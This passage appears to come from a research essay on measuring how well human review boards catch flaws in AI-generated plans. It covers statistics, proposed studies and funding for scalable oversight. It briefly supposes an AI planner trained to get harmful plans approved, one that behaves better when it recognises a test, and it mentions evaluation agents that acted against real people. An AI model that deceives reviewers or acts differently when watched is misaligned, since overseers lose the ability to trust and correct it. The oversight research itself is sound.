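| Hard to spot | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 (60%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |

The newer model no longer makes the easy errors, and reviewers still catch two of the five hard ones. Someone who saw only the overall detection rate could mistake its fall for a decline in people's ability to oversee AI.

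The drop from 8 misses to 3 can make the newer model look safer than it is. Reviewers miss three hard errors in every 100 outputs from either model, so if only hard errors can cause a disaster, the newer model is no safer than the old one.

A company may also use a better model more. If it produces more than about 2.7 times as many outputs as before, it will miss more errors in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half.

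Mathematics may be moving towards the right-hand side of the table. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper they write can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

Reviewers also change between rounds. They may improve with practice, as people perhaps did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, or get worse after handing most of their work to AI. Their effort may also change. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how mistaken beliefs about AI's progress affect people's effort. Less effort and subtler errors would both lower detection rates, so researchers couldn't tell from the rates alone which had caused a drop.

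As models improve, they eventually make too few errors on a given test to measure how often reviewers catch them. On Chandra's physics problems, GPT-6 Astra made only one mistake for reviewers to find. To tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards, researchers need nearly 400 independent verdicts on flawed outputs in each round. If each output gets one review, that takes about 2,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 20% of the time and about 40,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. If researchers switch to harder problems to get more errors, a change in the detection rate may come from the new problems.

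### What would make a trend usable

Researchers could include a fixed set of flawed outputs in every round to help separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the AI. Suppose reviewers first catch 60% of the flaws in both these anchor items and the current model's outputs. Two generations later, they catch 50% in the anchor items and 40% in the new model's outputs. Because the anchor flaws haven't changed, about half of the 20-point drop comes from the reviewers and half from flaws that are harder to catch.

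A reviewer who has seen an anchor item before may remember the flaw. To avoid this, Khan and colleagues used new questions in every experiment. Across their experiments with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in one form of debate ranged from 86% to 92%, partly because the questions and other conditions changed. Variation of that size could easily hide a real trend of a few points.

The better solution is to keep the questions and bring in new people, recruited, trained and paid in the same way each time. Some reviewers could also return, with different items, to show how much practice helps. Even then, the difficulty of the anchor items will change over time. Someone used to the fluent mistakes of 2028 models may find those of 2025 models obvious, or may no longer think to look for them.

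Each round also needs some outputs without flaws, and the proportion with flaws should stay the same across rounds, since people miss more flaws when flaws are rare. Researchers should report false alarms or use a score that includes them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks an AI judge through training by measuring the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. This correlation reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, and it depends less than accuracy does on how common errors are.

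Finally, the errors need to be weighted by severity, with the weights set before anyone knows the results. In a simple count, a mistake that leaves a paper's main conclusions intact, like those OSVerify found in OpenAI's papers, counts as much as one that invalidates a proof. For a factory, a missed spelling mistake might have a weight of 0, a month's delay 1 and a toxic leak 1,000. The detection rate and the expected harm could then both fall or both rise. *K2-Horizon* reports that models tend to confuse important errors in mathematics with harmless typos, so people may have to assign the weights themselves.

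### Where the line could break

Even a series that met all these conditions would be limited to plans that someone could grade. Once a planner surpassed the experts, they would lack much of the independent knowledge needed to catch its mistakes, and researchers would lose their most convenient way to grade its plans. The measurements would therefore become unreliable for superhuman planners, where the forecast is most needed.

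A detection rate that has declined steadily over several generations could still drop suddenly in the next. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of flaws in matters they understand better than the planner and 10% of all others. Over three generations, the first kind falls from 70% of flaws to 60% and then 50%, so the detection rate falls from 59% to 52% and then 45%. Extending this trend gives 38% for the next planner. But if that planner understands nearly everything the reviewers understand, and only 5% of its flaws are of the first kind, the reviewers will catch about 14%.

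How well software detects AI-written text can depend heavily on which model wrote it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), detectors trained on past models caught 57.9% of rewrites by GPT-5 but only 14.0% of those by a model called Muse-Glimmer, at the same 5% false alarm rate. People looking for flaws may adapt better than programs looking for a style, but a new model's mistakes may not resemble the old ones. Anthropic found in 2026 that models' failures became less consistent the longer the models reasoned, and that consistency had no steady relationship with capability.

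Detection rates might also fall gradually. A planner could surpass a board's chemists years before it knew as much about local suppliers as the board's engineers do, which would spread the decline over several generations. Better tools could even raise detection. Engels's model allows for bends, where the slope of either player's skill changes suddenly, but we can't locate the next bend using points from the straight part of a line.

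A board could reasonably use a well-kept series of detection rates to forecast the rate for the next model generation, as long as experts can still check a sample of the new planner's work and correct the forecast. Extending the trend to a planner whose work no expert can check requires assuming that nothing important changes at that point, and data from earlier planners can't test that assumption.

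## Studies that would come closer to the real task

Researchers could bring their studies much closer to the review of superhuman plans by using the strongest available model, giving reviewers the time and tools of a real board, and finding out afterwards which plans worked. Pessimists, optimists and people who doubt that laboratory detection rates transfer would expect different results, so the results could change some minds.

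### Task sandwiching

Ordinary sandwiching requires researchers to guess how unskilled the reviewers should be. Task sandwiching avoids this by using the strongest available model and the full review process that an organisation would use. Researchers instead choose a subject that somebody else knows better than both the model and the reviewers.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people can supervise an AI that does alignment research, a field in which even the best researchers know little. The developer could leave string theory out of the AI's training data, then train the AI to do string theory with the same methods the developer would use for alignment. The reviewers would know about as much string theory as alignment researchers know about alignment. String theorists, who can draw on decades of work, would then check the results.

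Retraining a leading model without string theory would be very expensive, and other physics papers would still contain traces of the field. Unpublished knowledge would be cheaper to use. For example, a battery company might have tested 300 coatings without publishing the results. The AI could plan how to develop a coating, a board could review the plan without seeing the results, and the company could compare the plan's claims with its tests. This would work even if the AI were a better chemist than anyone at the company, but only for claims the company had tested.

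In mathematics, researchers could test reviewers on work that no person could have produced. They could give mathematicians written proofs from a leading model, without telling them which are sound and which contain an error found only when someone tried to write the proof in Lean. The mathematicians would probably catch more errors than a board reviewing equally advanced plans, since proofs are easier to check.

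An AI that recognised the test could still behave better than it would in real use. Researchers could therefore add a worst case, in which they train the AI to get harmful plans approved. Suppose a board would accept two dangerous plans in 1,000 from an honest planner and 60 from a dishonest one, and there is a 10% chance that the planner is dishonest. The expected number is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8

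Most of that comes from the dishonest case, and the study can't supply the 10%.

### A year of reviewing software plans

A more direct study could use software projects that would take a skilled team several weeks, such as moving a fictional hospital's appointments to a new system. An AI would write the plans, and AI agents would carry them out on isolated computers. Researchers would then simulate a year of use to check whether any appointments went missing.

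The planner would write two plans for each of 1,000 projects. One would be its ordinary attempt. For the other, it would write 20 drafts and submit the one that a model of the reviewers rated most likely to pass. Eighteen teams of three specialists would review the plans over a year, spending two days on each.

| Design choice | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|
| Teams of specialists with two days, AI critics and the right to run tests | People may have missed flaws only because they were rushed, inexperienced or alone |
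| Plans for several weeks of work | Results from one function may not apply to a plan with many interacting parts |
| The strongest available model | Reviewers may have known things that a weaker model didn't |
| Half of the plans selected for approval | Ordinary mistakes may be easier to find than errors shaped to pass review |
| Reviewers don't know how many plans are flawed | People may search harder, or stop sooner, if they know what to expect |
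| Agents carry out approved plans and a random sample of rejected ones | An expert's answer key may share the reviewers' blind spots, and rejected plans may have been sound |
| The same projects and teams in both halves | Differences may come from harder projects or weaker teams |

Having people review whole plans would come closer to the real task, because a single planted flaw makes review easier. Ebadian and colleagues describe their scores as optimistic for this reason. A real proposal can have several weaknesses that affect one another, and the reviewer has no clean version to compare it with.

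The researchers wouldn't know which plans were flawed until agents had run them. They could run a pilot batch first and adjust the difficulty of the projects until about 20% of the ordinary plans failed. Selecting drafts for approval might change the failure rate, so they would have to report that rate for both halves.

The researchers wouldn't need to run every rejected plan. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 ordinary plans are flawed, and the teams reject 160 of these and 80 sound ones. Running all 760 approved plans would reveal the 40 flawed plans the teams missed. If the researchers then ran a random 60 of the 240 rejected plans, their estimate of the teams' detection rate on this batch would usually fall between 77% and 82%. If they instead ran every rejected plan but only a random quarter of the approved ones, the range would be 72% to 89%, because they would find only about ten of the misses.

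### How many flawed plans it takes

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flaws in ordinary plans and 80% in plans selected for approval. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of flawed plans needed in each half is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

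where 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that match those two standards. So each half needs about 200 flawed plans. If 5% of plans are flawed, that means about 4,000 reviews in each half.

The formula assumes that every verdict is independent, but verdicts from the same team will resemble each other. With 18 teams, each would judge about 11 flawed plans from each half. If the correlation between a team's verdicts were 0.05, 200 verdicts would measure the detection rate only as precisely as 133 independent ones. The comparison between the halves would lose less precision, because every team would review both kinds of plan.

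Recchia and colleagues show why researchers should fix the sample size in advance. They chose theirs by simulation, estimating that 106 people would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48. They then ran the study in two waves. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with GPT-4's research list did significantly worse than those without it. The difference was not significant in the second wave or overall. If the researchers had stopped after the first wave, they would have reported that the list did harm.

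Showing that reviewers almost never miss a flaw takes far more plans. If a board caught all of 300 flawed plans, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a board with that rate would have a 5% chance of catching them all:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its frequency is about 3/n. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in trials.

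A board would have to catch 600 out of 600 flawed plans to show that it misses no more than 0.5% of dangerous plans, the limit in the earlier example with 1,000 plans. If 5% of plans were flawed, that would take 12,000 reviews. A board that only just met the standard would pass this test about one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of passing, a board would have to miss fewer than one flawed plan in 2,600.

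### The price of rare flaws

Researchers can save a lot of money by making flaws more common. The table assumes two halves with 200 flawed plans each, three reviewers who spend two days on each plan, and pay of $800 a day.

| Share of plans that are flawed | Reviews in both halves | Working days | Reviewers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 4,800 | $3.8 million |
| 20% | 2,000 | 12,000 | $9.6 million |
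| 5% | 8,000 | 48,000 | $38 million |
| 1% | 40,000 | 240,000 | $192 million |

The cheaper versions may change how people review. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers searched noisy images for a letter. When extra targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had none, up from 13.5. They found more targets and probably raised more false alarms too. They also got feedback on the extra images, which may explain part of the change.

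There is no standard way to correct for this. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, even a study with targets in 10% of images may understate the problem, because misses increase further as targets become rarer. But in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, misses did not increase for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

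As a compromise, researchers could measure a board's ability to detect flaws (d') where flaws are common and its caution where they are rare. False alarms are easy to count when most plans are sound. Suppose a board has a d' of 1.8 when half of the plans are flawed, and rejects 3% of sound plans when flaws are rare. If d' stays the same, the board should catch about 47% of the rare flaws. If d' falls to 1.4, as it seemed to among the radiologists in the clinic, the board should catch only 32%. Researchers would need at least a small study with rare flaws to find out which forecast was closer.

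Another way to save money is to add test plans to work that people already do. Evans and colleagues inserted test cases among the ordinary mammograms that radiologists were already reading, so they didn't have to pay for thousands of extra readings. The inserted cases had made-up names and record numbers, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks.

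A software company that reviews thousands of changes a year could do the same, as long as its system blocked any test change that a reviewer approved. A factory board that got two extra flawed plans a year would take a century to judge 200, though 100 boards could do it in a year.

### What review adds to trusting the planner

Any such study should include a baseline of accepting every plan the planner submits. If 50 of 1,000 plans are flawed, accepting every plan gives the right verdict on 950. A board that catches 80% of the flawed plans and rejects 10% of the sound ones gives the right verdict on only 895. It prevents 40 bad approvals but rejects 95 sound plans. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the board does better than the baseline only if a bad approval does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection.

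Researchers should also ask the planner to check its own plans and withdraw any that it doubts. If it withdrew most of the flawed plans, a board might achieve a high detection rate mainly by finding the same flaws. Researchers should therefore measure the share of flaws that the board catches in the plans that the planner did not withdraw.

The planner's argument for its plan may help reviewers or mislead them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests which happens with shorter answers. It compares debate with judging the answer alone and with a consultancy in which the AI never has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. In the software study, some teams could see only the plan while others also saw the planner's argument.

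Recchia and colleagues add that reviewers may lean towards an AI's answer before they see any argument, because they expect the AI to be right. They want researchers to test whether oversight methods still work when reviewers lean this way. The software teams could therefore first see the planner's record of successful projects, as a real board would.

### Publishing the forecast before the test

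A realistic study would measure how often people detect errors in its own setting. To test whether cheap studies predict such rates, researchers could run a cheap study and publish a forecast based on its results before running the realistic study.

Suppose 100 freelancers each review short software plans for two hours and miss 40% of the flawed ones. Before the year-long study starts, pessimists and optimists could forecast what share of flaws the specialists will miss in the plans selected for approval. Pessimists might forecast 50% to 80%, and optimists 10% to 30%. Committing to these forecasts in advance would make it harder for either group to explain the result away.

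People who think the rates don't transfer would instead predict that knowing the result of the cheap study won't help anyone forecast the result of the realistic one. Researchers could test this by randomly splitting forecasters into two groups and showing the cheap study to only one. If, for example, the informed forecasters were wrong by 10 percentage points on average and the others by 22, the cheap study would have improved the forecasts. One pair of studies could produce this result by chance, so researchers would need perhaps a dozen pairs, with different tasks and reviewers. They could start with less expensive pairs, for instance by using one-hour reviews to predict the results of two-day reviews.

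The forecasts should cover the direction of effects as well as rates. For example, forecasters could predict whether a second day of review will reduce misses, or whether selection for approval will increase them. A cheap study might predict the directions correctly even if it gets every rate wrong, and that would still help a company choose between review procedures.

Breast screening offers a partial precedent. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compared the test scores of 41 readers with changes in how many cancers they found in real work. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.69), while those who cleared more of the healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.53). Readers who already flagged cases readily may just have come to flag them more readily. The study was observational,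 and it shows which readers improved more, not whether test scores can forecast how many cancers a group will miss.

Researchers could make a new forecast of how well people could oversee each stronger planner before it appeared. If forecasts based on older planners kept failing for newer ones, people would have good reason to distrust a forecast for a superhuman planner.

### Research agendas and funding

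In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute calls for trials of people who audit suspicious AI activity. It expects nearly all the work these auditors see to be fine, often in code they don't know, and wants ways to help them catch the rare failures. One setting it suggests is a search for real vulnerabilities in unfamiliar software.

The agenda also calls for human tests of oversight methods that AI models can't yet carry out well, and for small trials to improve the design of later studies. One proposed test checks whether slight changes in what people see lead to very different verdicts. The agenda doesn't mention carrying out rejected plans or publishing forecasts in advance. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* covers the related problem of assessing AI on tasks where people lack the expertise, money or time to judge the results.

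AI companies have published little that would help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. It also reports no known research on how people could review very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

Money is available, but not on the scale of the software study. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of its Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, including some in cognitive science. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the total at over £27 million, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The largest grant might pay for about 250 of the two-day team reviews. If half of the plans were flawed, that would be enough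 reviews to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 96%, but not from one of 90%.

The institute announced another round for the summer of 2026. It later said on its website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Consent, safety and remaining limits

Researchers have to decide how much to tell reviewers about the test plans. Evans's radiologists did not learn that a case had been inserted unless they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. The volunteers in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* knew about the extra targets from the start, because the researchers thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic.

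People also drop out of long studies. Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers to carry out ideas, and 43 finished. They paid $20 an hour and a $600 completion bonus, and let people keep the projects and develop them into papers. At those rates, the 43 projects cost about $114,000, and the reviews added about $9,000. Paying people on the same terms to carry out 1,600 software plans would cost over $4 million, so the software study relies on agents. Si and colleagues considered agents too unreliable for such work in 2025, but agents have improved a lot since.

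Using agents adds risks, especially when they carry out plans that specialists have rejected. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a test. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them before resuming most of its work. The software study would need similar precautions, and its researchers would have to keep strict control of any model they had trained to mislead reviewers. Even with these precautions, some rejected plans would be too dangerous to run.

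Other limits would remain however large the budget. Bowkis and colleagues point out that oversight methods usually break a hard question into parts and assume that a person can judge each part correctly. Experts may still disagree about some of the parts, such as how much an experiment really shows. Researchers could measure that disagreement by adding reviewers, without settling who was right.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that separate pieces of AI research can share the same mistake. If 300 flawed plans from one planner contained only 30 different mistakes, a board that caught all 300 would show only that it probably misses fewer than about 10% of the kinds of mistake that planner makes. More plans from the same planner might repeat those 30 mistakes.

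A year-long study would finish after developers had replaced the model it tested. Researchers could then check a small sample of the new model's plans to see whether people still detected errors at the same rate.
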